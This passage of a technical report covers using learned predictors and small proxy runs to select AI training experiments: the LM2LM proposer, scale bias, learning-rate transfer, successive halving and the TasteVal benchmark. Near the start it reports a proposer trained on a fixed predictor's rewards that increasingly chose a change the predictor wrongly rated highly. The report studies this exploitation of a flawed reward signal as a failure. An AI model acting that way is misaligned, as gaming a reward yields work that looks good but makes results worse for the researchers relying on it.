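Lin and colleagues trained a second proposer whose predictor kept the original 100 records throughout. To test both predictors, they ran four new proposals for each of 60 held-out research states at several points in training. For this test, they extended LM2LM to 128 updates and added a fourth round of real runs, which brought the total to 236 runs.

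With fixed records, the predictor ranked 72% of pairs correctly after 16 updates and 37% after 128, which is worse than guessing. With new records, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. The two proposers were making different proposals by then, so Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the records by scoring LM2LM's own proposals with both sets. After 96 updates, accuracy on those proposals was 46% with the fixed records and 61% with the new ones.

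One example of this failure involves changing the number of tokens that NanoChat's optimiser uses in each step. The original records didn't include this change. GPT-6-sol predicted a reward between +0.7 and +1.25 for it, but the real reward averaged about −1.46. When the records were kept fixed, the share of NanoChat proposals that used this change rose from about 30% to 79% within 64 updates.

LM2LM's first round of real runs included seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the recipe worse. GPT-6-sol then gave the change a score of −1.66. Its share of proposals still rose to 45% before the proposer adapted to the new rewards, then fell to 8% by update 64.

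#### Which proposals to run

When Lin and colleagues chose the proposals for real runs at random, the average gain on ordinary language models fell from 0.0171 to 0.0108 bits per byte. The first random batch did not include the NanoChat change, whose share rose to 80% before the second batch corrected it.

The random batch also included a new way of mixing information between tokens that happened to help on one OLMo task. GPT-6-sol began to reward it, and by the end it appeared in 53% of the proposals for held-out OLMo tasks, where it made the loss worse by 0.0164 on average. A real result is reliable evidence only about the task it comes from, and a single run may also be lucky. LM2LM runs each selected proposal only once, so it can make the same kind of error, although choosing the top-rated proposals avoided this one.

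### How good the trained proposer is

Lin and colleagues compared LM2LM's proposals with those GPT-6-sol made with and without 300 real records in its prompt. The table shows average gains on ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Model family | Research states | GPT-6-sol | GPT-6-sol with 300 records | LM2LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | 5.5 | −1.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 20.2 | 29.8 | 67.6 |
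| NanoChat | 17 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Marin | 2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| All | 60 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 17.1 |

LM2LM beat GPT-6-sol with records in only 52% of research states. Its overall average gain was almost three times as high, but about four-fifths of its total gain came from Qwen3. On NanoChat, the heavily tuned recipe, LM2LM lost in all 17 states. The new records prevented a much larger loss there (the proposer trained with fixed records averaged −10.8) but did not produce an improvement. LM2LM's advantage was more consistent on diffusion language models, where it did better in 72% of states.

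Even so, a smaller model trained with GPT-6-sol's predictions as rewards could match or beat GPT-6-sol at proposing changes. Evidently GPT-6-sol can identify some good proposals that it would not usually generate.

#### An unfamiliar model family

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues removed every Qwen3 task and record from training. On Qwen3, the new proposer gained 0.054 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6-sol with records from the other families. It won in 62.5% of states, so a few large successes again account for much of the difference.

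This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it comes from 12 research states on two small models. Qwen3 also shares its training data and tests with OLMo-3 and Marin, which stayed in the training set. A model family with different data would be a harder test.

#### What it cost

The 200 real runs used 2,758 GPU-hours. The runs and GPT-6-sol's predictions together cost about $40,100. Training the proposer cost another $16,100. The total of roughly $56,000 is slightly less than the $60,000 that the 300 records in GPT-6-sol's prompt cost. Neither figure includes the cost of the language models that wrote the proposals and turned them into code.

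The estimate of over $16 million for training on real runs is based on 45 GPU-hours per run, but LM2LM's real runs averaged about 14 GPU-hours. At that rate, running all 24,600 proposals would have cost about $4.8 million, so a fairer estimate is that predictions made the whole procedure about 85 times cheaper.

### How often the predictor meets reality

LM2LM corrects its predictor much as MuZero does, the game program that learns its own model of the rules. Both tend to try the options with the best predicted results, and both learn from the real results.

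MuZero plays real games throughout training, so the results continuously correct its model's predictions. LM2LM had three rounds of corrections. Between the first and second, the proposer wrote about 6,000 proposals that GPT-6-sol scored using the same records, so a mistaken prediction could influence thousands of proposals before the next correction. MuZero also retrains its model on the new results, while GPT-6-sol's weights stay fixed and only its prompt changes.

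The methods differ greatly in how many real runs they need:

| Method | Predictor | Real runs to prepare it | Real runs during search or training | What the experiments train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeAgent | general-purpose language model | none | the candidates left after filtering | Kaggle models |
| MLE-World | 4 billion weights | 497,056 programs | 17 to 36 per eight-hour search, with the gate | Kaggle models |
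| DSWorld | 8 billion weights | about 8,000 operations | all quick operations | Kaggle models |
| WMRL | 4 or 9 billion weights | none | about 10% of groups | Kaggle models |
| LM2LM | GPT-6-sol | 100 | 100, or 136 with a fourth round | small language models |

LM2LM's held-out tests used language models with 115 to 486 million weights, and the 100 runs that corrected its predictor averaged about 11 GPU-hours each. A laboratory could not afford 100 such runs at the size of its largest models. It would have to correct the predictor with results from smaller models, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

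## Small training runs as stand-ins for large ones

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at leading AI companies routinely train small models to decide what text to train a large model on. The small training run is called a proxy run, and the large one is called the target run.

Proxy runs take very little compute compared with large runs. A larger model needs more compute for each token and more tokens to make good use of its size. If tokens grow in proportion to weights, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with 1 billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A team can therefore collect almost as many outcomes as it wants, as long as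 it accepts that they come from small models.

### Seed noise and scale bias

Suppose a team compares the gradual and steep learning-rate schedules on a small model, with *n* runs of each. Let *D* be the true advantage of the gradual schedule in the target run. Then

measured advantage = *D* + scale bias + seed noise

The scale bias is the difference between the schedule's true advantage at the small size and its true advantage at the target size. It is the same in every repeat. Seed noise differs from run to run, so averaging shrinks it. If one run has seed noise *s*, the typical error of the comparison is

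typical error = √(bias² + 2*s*²/*n*)

Suppose the gradual schedule is better by 0.02 on the small model and worse by 0.01 on the large one, so the bias is 0.03. With *s* = 0.01:

| Runs per schedule | Seed noise in the comparison | Typical error | Chance of choosing the gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 99.8% |
| 16 | 0.0035 | 0.030 | nearly 100% |

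Extra runs bring the noise towards zero, but the error stays at 0.03. They even make the decision slightly worse, because they remove the 8% chance the team had of picking the right schedule by luck with one run of each.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) makes the same distinction in terms borrowed from the social sciences. Enough proxy runs can give a study statistical validity, meaning a reliable estimate of the effect in small models. Establishing external validity, meaning that the effect also holds for the large model, requires further experiments at a larger scale.

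Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested how many times training should pass over a scarce collection of 100 million tokens mixed with ordinary web text. When the collection was mathematical text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 in a model with 50 million weights. With 80 million weights, 8 passes gave a loss 0.10 lower than 16. With 520 million, 8 passes lowered the loss by about 0.5 in two separate experiments, and were better in all 12 pairs of runs. The 520-million-weight model also needed only half as many training tokens with 8 passes as with 16.

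Wang and Kanamori give the exact condition for such a reversal. The small-scale winner loses when moving to the larger size shifts the gap between the two candidates against it by more than its original lead. More small runs measure the lead more precisely but contain no information about the shift.

Results that are very repeatable at one model size can still be poor predictors of results at another. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested language models on 50 artificial worlds, each with its own causes and effects. Among models with 25 million weights, the ranking of the worlds by test result correlated at 0.87 between seeds. Between models with 25 million and 1 billion weights, the correlation was 0.08. The difference between the study's two training methods persisted at the larger size, so an average effect can carry over even when the ranking of the worlds does not.

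### Ranking candidates at a single small size

The simplest way to use proxy runs is to train one small model on each candidate dataset and choose the dataset whose model performs best. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this finds the better training data. They trained models on 25 data recipes, which differed in their sources of text and in how strictly they removed duplicates and low-quality pages. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds per size, for 1,050 models. Below the largest size, most runs with the second and third seeds stopped a quarter of the way to the target budget. The whole set took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

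The true ranking of the recipes came from the average of the three largest models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the recipes with models of 150 million weights put about 80% of pairs in the right order, using roughly 2% of the compute of a target run. By the bell-curve formula given earlier, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8, so the recipe that ranks first among the small models should have about four-fifths of the best recipe's advantage over the average one.

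The accuracy of the decisions depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, was predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models did little better than guessing. Scoring the probability of the correct answer often helped, as in the work of Heineman and colleagues. It raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

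#### Why a very small learning rate helps

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every recipe at a given size, but in practice a company tunes its large model's settings to the data it has chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore tuned the target model separately for each of 23 data recipes, which took more than 20,000 training runs in all. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy models of 70 to 125 million weights and the tuned target was below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. On the bell-curve scale, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to about 78% and 88% of pairs in the right order.

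Very small learning rates also improved the choice of data. When a team could take only the few top-ranked recipes to the large scale, relying on proxies with standard learning rates could raise its validation loss by more than 0.25. With very small rates, the increase was close to zero.

The reason lies in what one training update does. If *η* is the learning rate, the change in validation loss after one update is approximately

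change in loss ≈ −*η* × *g* + (*η*²/2) × *h*

Here *g* measures how well a step that suits the training data also suits the validation text. The curvature *h* measures how sharply the loss bends upwards along that step, which is the penalty for stepping too far. Take two datasets with invented values:

| | *g* | *h* | Change at *η* = 0.01 | Change at *η* = 0.1 | Change at the best *η* for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
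| Dataset A | 2.0 | 30 | −0.0185 | −0.050 | −0.067 |
| Dataset B | 1.2 | 12 | −0.0114 | −0.060 | −0.060 |

Dataset B ranks above A at a learning rate of 0.1, because that happens to be B's best rate and is too high for A. When each dataset is trained at its own best rate, A ranks higher. A also ranks higher at the very small rate, because the curvature term shrinks with the square of *η* and almost disappears. The proxy is then a poorly trained language model, but the team needs only its ranking of the datasets.

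This does not work for every pair of values. If A's curvature were 40 instead of 30, B would win after tuning, but A would still win at the small rate. The method therefore relies on a regularity in real data. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a model's loss at a very small rate closely tracked its best loss after tuning, and that rankings at very small rates hardly changed with model size. They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network. They tested models with up to 1 billion weights, and only in training that passes over the data once, so their tests do not cover the kind of repeated data that Wang and Kanamori studied.

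### Fitting a curve and extrapolating it

A team that trains each candidate at several sizes can follow the trend instead of relying on one ranking. The usual formula, called a scaling law, has the same form as the power law for learning curves given earlier, with training compute *C* in place of the number of updates:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

Here *L* is the final loss, and *E* is the floor it approaches as the team adds compute. *A* is how far the loss is above *E* when *C* = 1, and *a* determines how fast the loss falls.

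Suppose a team is choosing between two network designs with these curves, and measures compute in multiples of its smallest run:

design X: *L* = 2 + 1.0 × *C*^(−0.15)
design Y: *L* = 2 + 1.2 × *C*^(−0.20)

| Compute | Loss of X | Loss of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 2.19 |

X wins both small comparisons, by 0.20 and 0.05, both far above the seed noise of 0.01. But Y's loss falls faster as compute increases, and the curves cross where *C*^0.05 = 1.2, at a compute of about 38. At 1,000 units Y is ahead by 0.05, and X would need about 3,000 units to reach the same loss. A team that ranks the designs at a compute of 10 would therefore pick X, when fitting the curves correctly would have led it to pick Y.

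These curves are hard to fit correctly because small errors grow as the forecast goes further beyond the data. Suppose the team fits X's curve to its results at 1, 10 and 100 units, and seed noise shifts the middle result by 0.01. The estimate of *E* then comes out at 1.78 or 2.13 instead of 2.00, depending on the direction of the error. The forecast for 10,000 units moves by about 0.04, and Y's real lead there is only 0.06. Unlike scale bias, this error shrinks if the team repeats the small runs, provided the formula still holds at the larger size.

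Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating the results of their data recipes to larger models. None was better for choosing a recipe than ranking the recipes at a single model size with the same compute. The observed trends often crossed, so extrapolation could in principle have improved on that ranking, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

#### Tuning the small models

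Researchers have often reported that scaling laws break down in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues attribute much of this to poor tuning. They trained models of 4 to 34 million weights with randomly chosen configurations and fitted a curve to the best results at each size. With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 it was still unreliable. With 64 it was clear, and with 256 it accurately predicted the losses of models several times larger.

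Small models need more tuning because a smaller share of configurations works well for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 73% chance of including a good configuration at the larger size but only a 28% chance at the smaller one, where reaching 73% takes 16 tries. If a team tries only a few settings on a tiny model, its comparisons may reflect luck in which settings it tried.

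Lourie, Cho and colleagues then used thoroughly tuned small models to revisit whether a language model's normalisation layers should go before or after each main block of the network, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the model's internal numbers in a workable range. The team compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million weights, using about as much compute as five training runs of a 1-billion-weight model. Over this range, normalising first scaled better and was easier to tune, which agrees with today's practice. The forecast for much larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same floor, *E*. Normalising first stayed ahead if they did, but if each had its own, the curves eventually crossed and the other design won. The team relied on the comparison near the sizes they had tested and put little trust in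 the distant crossing.

### Improvements that shrink or grow with scale

The standard optimiser for language models is AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming that these reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten of them after careful tuning. Some of the claimed gains came from badly tuned baselines. Changing the learning rate alone made one widely used AdamW recipe twice as fast.

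The real gains shrank as the models grew. The best optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 130 million weights, needing 29% fewer training tokens, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion, needing 9% fewer. At the larger size, the lower loss no longer led to better benchmark scores. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon, one of the best optimisers in the smaller tests, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with 20 tokens per weight. Wen, Hall and colleagues did not run that test, and the predicted difference is small, so this is weak evidence that Muon falls behind AdamW at that size. The shrinking gain is much better established because they measured it directly.

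Other improvements grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain altogether. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes gave 7.9.

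Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of language network, with transformers, the kind used today. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of 2023 and found that an LSTM would need several hundred times as much. A researcher who had compared the two on small models would have seen a useful improvement, but not one large enough to transform the field.

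The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million weights. The 2024 study also looked for changes in the scaling exponent *a* and reported that their contribution was negligible. But its data came from published models, which differed in many ways at once, while Gundlach and colleagues trained the two kinds of network side by side, and their direct measurements show the gap widening.

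They also found that a modern transformer and an early one that lacked most later refinements improved at nearly the same rate with scale. Small runs can therefore measure many ordinary refinements quite well. They are most likely to underestimate the rare change that matters most, and they could lead researchers to reject a change that hurts small models but helps large ones, as with design Y. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past improvements may favour large scales because researchers developed them while compute was growing. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find more improvements that work at the scale they have.

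### Carrying the learning rate over to a wider network

A team can sometimes calculate how the best learning rate changes with network size and remove most of the scale bias. A network's width is the number of units in each layer, and each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer before it. When an update shifts all the incoming weights in a coordinated way, the effects add up, so a layer 32 times as wide changes its output by about 32 times as much at the same learning rate. A rate that suits a narrow network can therefore make a wide one diverge, meaning its loss climbs out of control.

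The *maximal update parametrisation*, or muP, compensates for this. With Adam-type optimisers, it divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the factor by which the width has grown. It also rescales the output layer and the random starting weights. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.008, the hidden layers of a network with a width of 8,192 get

0.008 × 256 / 8,192 = 0.00025

The rescaling is meant to keep the size of each update in proportion to the weights at any width, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that, for networks with only linear layers, the best base learning rate under this rescaling approaches a constant as width increases. Without the rescaling, it falls towards zero.

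*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced the tuning method, tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The method does not cover settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the network.

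Later work has questioned how much of the success is due to muP. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, keeps the updates in proportion. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared muP with a formula fitted to the best learning rates of models with 550 million to 3 billion weights:

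best rate = 38.46 × *N*^(−0.222) × *D*^(−0.351)

where *N* is the number of weights and, in this formula only, *D* is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many weights lower the rate to 60% of its previous value, and ten times as many tokens lower it to 45%. On models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens, the fitted formula gave better benchmark results than muP throughout training.

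Either method can be slightly wrong without much harm. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the logarithm of the learning rate, so halving that error cuts the excess loss to a quarter. Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted similar formulas for AdamW's settings and checked them with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. But when choosing between two designs, even a small error in the forecast can lead to the wrong choice.

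### Successive halving

A team with many candidates can also spread its tests over several scales. *Successive halving* starts all of the candidates on a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest and repeats until one remains. With 16 candidates and a full run of 16 units:

| Round | Candidates | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
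| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The total is 80 units, compared with 256 for training every candidate in full. If each round continues the same runs instead of starting larger ones, the total falls to 48.

The method works when the eventual winner is never in the bottom half. A candidate like design Y, which trails badly at first, may be eliminated in the first round. Continuing the same runs adds another risk. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so an optimiser that is behind halfway may still finish first. The risk seems smaller for data recipes. Magnusson and colleagues found that choosing recipes from unfinished runs worked as well as choosing them from finished smaller runs that used the same compute. Forecasting how each run will end, as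 described earlier, can also protect candidates that start slowly.

Wang and Kanamori tested a related method that uses the trend across model sizes to narrow seven possible numbers of passes over the scarce data to three. They measured how far each number was behind the best one at 35, 50 and 80 million weights. They then fitted a straight line to each number's gaps against the logarithm of model size and kept the three with the smallest predicted gap for the large model. On collections of medical papers and court decisions, these three included the best of the seven at 520 million weights. Keeping the three that had done best at 80 million would have raised the loss by 0.21 on the medical papers and 0.66 on the court decisions. Using only the winner at 80 million would have raised it by 0.85 and 2.49.

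Including the small runs, the method would use about a third of the compute needed to test all seven numbers on the large model. It still needs three large runs, which are feasible for a team at 520 million weights but probably not at the size of its largest model.

### What small models cannot show

Small runs are most useful when the choice being tested already affects a small model. For example, a model with 100 million weights can learn more from one dataset than from another, and its loss changes visibly with the learning rate. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so small runs produce no results on them to extrapolate.

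Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test depends on the loss *L* as

accuracy = 25% + 70% / (1 + e^(20 × (*L* − 2.3)))

A model with a loss of 2.7 gets 25% accuracy and one with a loss of 2.5 gets 26%, so both appear to be at chance. At a loss of 2.3, accuracy is 60%. Even a team that knew the exact formula relating loss to accuracy would forecast poorly, because an error of 0.04 in a predicted loss of 2.3 means the accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. In practice, teams also have to estimate the formula, often from models whose accuracy is still near chance.

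*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how benchmark performance varies with training loss. A simple scaling law fitted closely in 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. König and colleagues report that loss itself has been predicted more reliably. In one case, developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions often failed when the data or other parts of the training recipe changed along with the scale.

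Lourie, Cho and colleagues therefore recommend comparing designs by loss rather than benchmark scores. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities if they have equal loss, even when nobody can predict those abilities. Comparing losses does not help a team choose its data, since two models trained on different text can have the same loss and be good at different things. Magnusson and colleagues' 80% is encouraging partly because they scored data recipes on benchmarks, but they chose benchmarks on which models of up to 1 billion weights already did better than chance.

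Reinforcement learning is a harder case because, as in the Atari games that rarely award points, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts contains no success 94% of the time, and two recipes will look equally useless. A larger model that solves the problem once in five attempts gets a reward in practically every batch, so the difference between the recipes can become visible. Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their study and noted that it may have scale effects of its own. The tests described here covered data, optimisers and learning rates, and they are not evidence that reinforcement learning recipes transfer from small models to large ones.

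Training can also become unstable only at large sizes, so a small run that finishes smoothly can't rule out instability in a larger one. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, used muP to transfer a learning rate from a small network to larger ones. This worked well until the networks became large, when training became clearly unstable.

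### Small boards in Go

Go programs can use small boards in much the same way. A 9×9 board has 81 points and a full board has 361, so each position takes about 4.5 times less computation to evaluate and a game has about 4.5 times fewer moves. A 9×9 game therefore takes roughly 20 times less computation. The network detects the same local patterns all over the board, so what it learns about captures on 9×9 helps it early in training on 19×19. KataGo trained a single network on a mixture of board sizes. In Hex, Jones found that the playing strength a program reaches with a given amount of compute changes predictably with board size, so results on small boards can be used to forecast results on larger ones.

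Small boards have a scale bias too. Eric Jang pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a player can accept losing stones in one place to gain more elsewhere, and that this trade-off between local fights and the whole board becomes more complex as the board grows. A program trained only on 9×9 boards would have little experience of the more complex trade-offs, even after a million more games.

A Go program can find and correct errors it learned on a small board by playing on the full board. KataGo averages about 10 seconds of GPU time per game, so 1,000 games take less than three GPU-hours. König and colleagues, however, describe the largest language models as so expensive that developers can train them only once. A laboratory that discovers a scale bias at that size has already used the compute that the proxy runs were meant to save.

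## What the difference means for savings in experimental compute

AlphaZero's value network learned from tens of millions of games, and no laboratory can do that many large training runs. A model trained to evaluate experiments would therefore be impossible if it needed as many outcomes as one that evaluates chess positions. Human researchers evidently need far fewer, since they get feedback on their own ideas only a few times a year.

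Most of what a researcher knows comes from sources that a Go program starting from random play doesn't have. Papers report experiments that other people have already run. Theory explains why a learning rate that suits a narrow network can be too high for a wide one. Researchers can also use partial results to stop a run early, such as when its loss climbs out of control in the first ten minutes.

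Language models can use the same sources. Claude Opus 5 ranked untried changes with a mean rank correlation of 0.51 before reading any past records, and LM2LM trained its proposer with 200 real runs. The number of outcomes needed to train the judgement, *M* in the break-even condition given at the start, may therefore be in the hundreds.

But a laboratory may have to keep spending compute on *M*. The essay *Research is exploration* treats research taste as something that loses value as the field moves on, which would limit the benefit of reading every textbook once. Nobody has measured how fast this knowledge goes out of date, but if half of what a model learned from 200 runs were out of date after a year, the laboratory would need about 100 new runs a year to keep the model's judgement at the same level.

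### The TasteVal experiment

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published the most direct test so far of how well models choose experiments. Their test, TasteVal, has eight tasks, whose details they keep secret so that models can't train on them. In an example task that they wrote but didn't use, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model on. The score is the model's average loss across the languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text as well as which pages to discard.

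To separate taste from programming skill, the model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours of wall-clock time. The model under test sees validation scores, but the attempt is graded on a hidden test score.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They worked under the same limits and with the same coding model, but none could use AI to design experiments. Each first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

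Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier at the final score of the weaker of the two attempts. They tested 20 models, with six attempts per task.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best multiplier (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Doubling time of the multiplier since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.7 to 5.0 |
| Doubling time before that | 14.0 months | 6.6 to 54 |
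| Doubling time of the final score | 14.6 months | 8.4 to 29.8 |

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on average, including the chip and the coding model, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. The interval around 2.30 is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks. A model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, so eight others could have given quite a different average. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

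The last row of the table measures how far the final result is above a deliberately weak starting solution, on a scale where the expert's result is 1. It shows no acceleration, which is consistent with the second row if each doubling of compute adds about 0.2 to the score. At these rates, the multiplier doubles four times in a year while a final score of 1 rises to about 1.8. Recent models reach the expert's result much sooner, and further compute then improves their result modestly.

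#### Predicting the scores

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The models could read the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. The researchers divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores up to that point. If the scores had changed by an average of 0.10 and a prediction was off by 0.05, the scaled error was 0.5.

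Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.608. To find the lowest possible error, the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new seeds. A forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would still have an error of at least 0.211, because single results vary. The true minimum is probably higher, since the coding model can also implement the same description in different ways.

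The best models have closed half the gap between a forecasting error of 0.608 and one of 0.211, and if the current trend continues, later models will close 90% of it by about October 2030. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so better forecasts of scores probably explain little of the growth in a multiplier that doubles every three months. The multiplier may be growing because recent models propose better experiments.

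#### Repeated runs and new methods

In the best human attempts, people first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed but still did well, probably because noise was low on these tasks. On a recipe where the remaining improvements are half the size of the seed noise, an agent that never repeats a run would often mistake chance variation for improvement.

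None of the 540 final submissions the researchers classified contained an invented method, meaning one with a major component that does not exist in the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of the attempts. Most good submissions combined published methods. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip may leave too little room for invention, and the result doesn't show that people would invent more under the same conditions.

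### Why TasteVal may overstate the savings

TasteVal's tasks resemble games more than most AI research does. The whole budget of 40 GPU-hours is smaller than the single 45-GPU-hour run that Lin and colleagues price, although that run uses a faster chip. Scoring a submission usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, so a model can correct a bad guess many times in one attempt, which it couldn't do with training runs that last for weeks.

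The researcher also knows exactly what to improve. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data and the scoring function, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also biased against the models, because the experts had kept their scores. Still, a loss of about half is plausible. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt, but Opus 4.5 usually made them from its training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

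Someone else has also already picked the problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to choosing a problem by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. Nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have produced better research.

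Some features of TasteVal suggest the opposite. The models spent about a thirtieth as much money as the experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to improve the models' performance. When they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no change. The model also began to write down predictions and conditions for stopping a run.

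### The case for bounded savings

Suppose a team has a fixed pool of 60 possible changes. If its predictor has an *R*² of 0.49, as in the Kaggle tests, the change it ranks first has on average 0.7 of the best change's advantage over the average change. A perfect predictor would always pick the best change, so better prediction can increase the average gain from this pool by a factor of at most 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4.

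The number of experiments saved can differ by much more than a factor of 1.4. The imperfect predictor's top-ranked change is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. To find one that good by testing changes at random, even without noise, the team would need about 12 runs. The imperfect predictor therefore replaces about 12 runs, and a perfect one would replace 60. This fivefold difference in runs corresponds to a much smaller difference in gain because the best result improves slowly as more changes are tested.

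Noise also limits the savings. A predictor has to be trained on results that vary by chance, and a team needs repeated runs to find out whether to trust it. For effects half the size of the seed noise, that takes 63 runs of each recipe, however well the team chose the recipes.

Finally, better selection can save only the compute that goes on experiments. Suppose experiments take 60% of a laboratory's research compute, and the rest goes on final runs and synthetic data. A multiplier of 2.3 reduces the total to

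0.4 + 0.6 / 2.3 ≈ 0.66

of what it was. Even if experiments cost nothing, the total could not fall below 0.4.

### The case for compounding

The opposing argument is that the savings compound, because every real run adds to the records and so improves the next prediction. The pool of candidates also improves as researchers, human or artificial, get better at proposing them.

The first of these effects soon reaches a limit. In tests by Wang and colleagues, past records raised the mean rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the increase multiplies the expected gain from the top choice by 1.5. Going from 0.77 to 1 would multiply the gain by only a further 1.3, and noise prevents a perfect correlation.

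Gains from better pools have no such ceiling. Suppose the changes in a pool raise the loss by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 60 should then lower the loss by about 0.013. If a better proposer brings the average effect to zero with the same spread, the best of 60 lowers the loss by about 0.023, with no change in the predictor. The team can then start its next search from the improved recipe.

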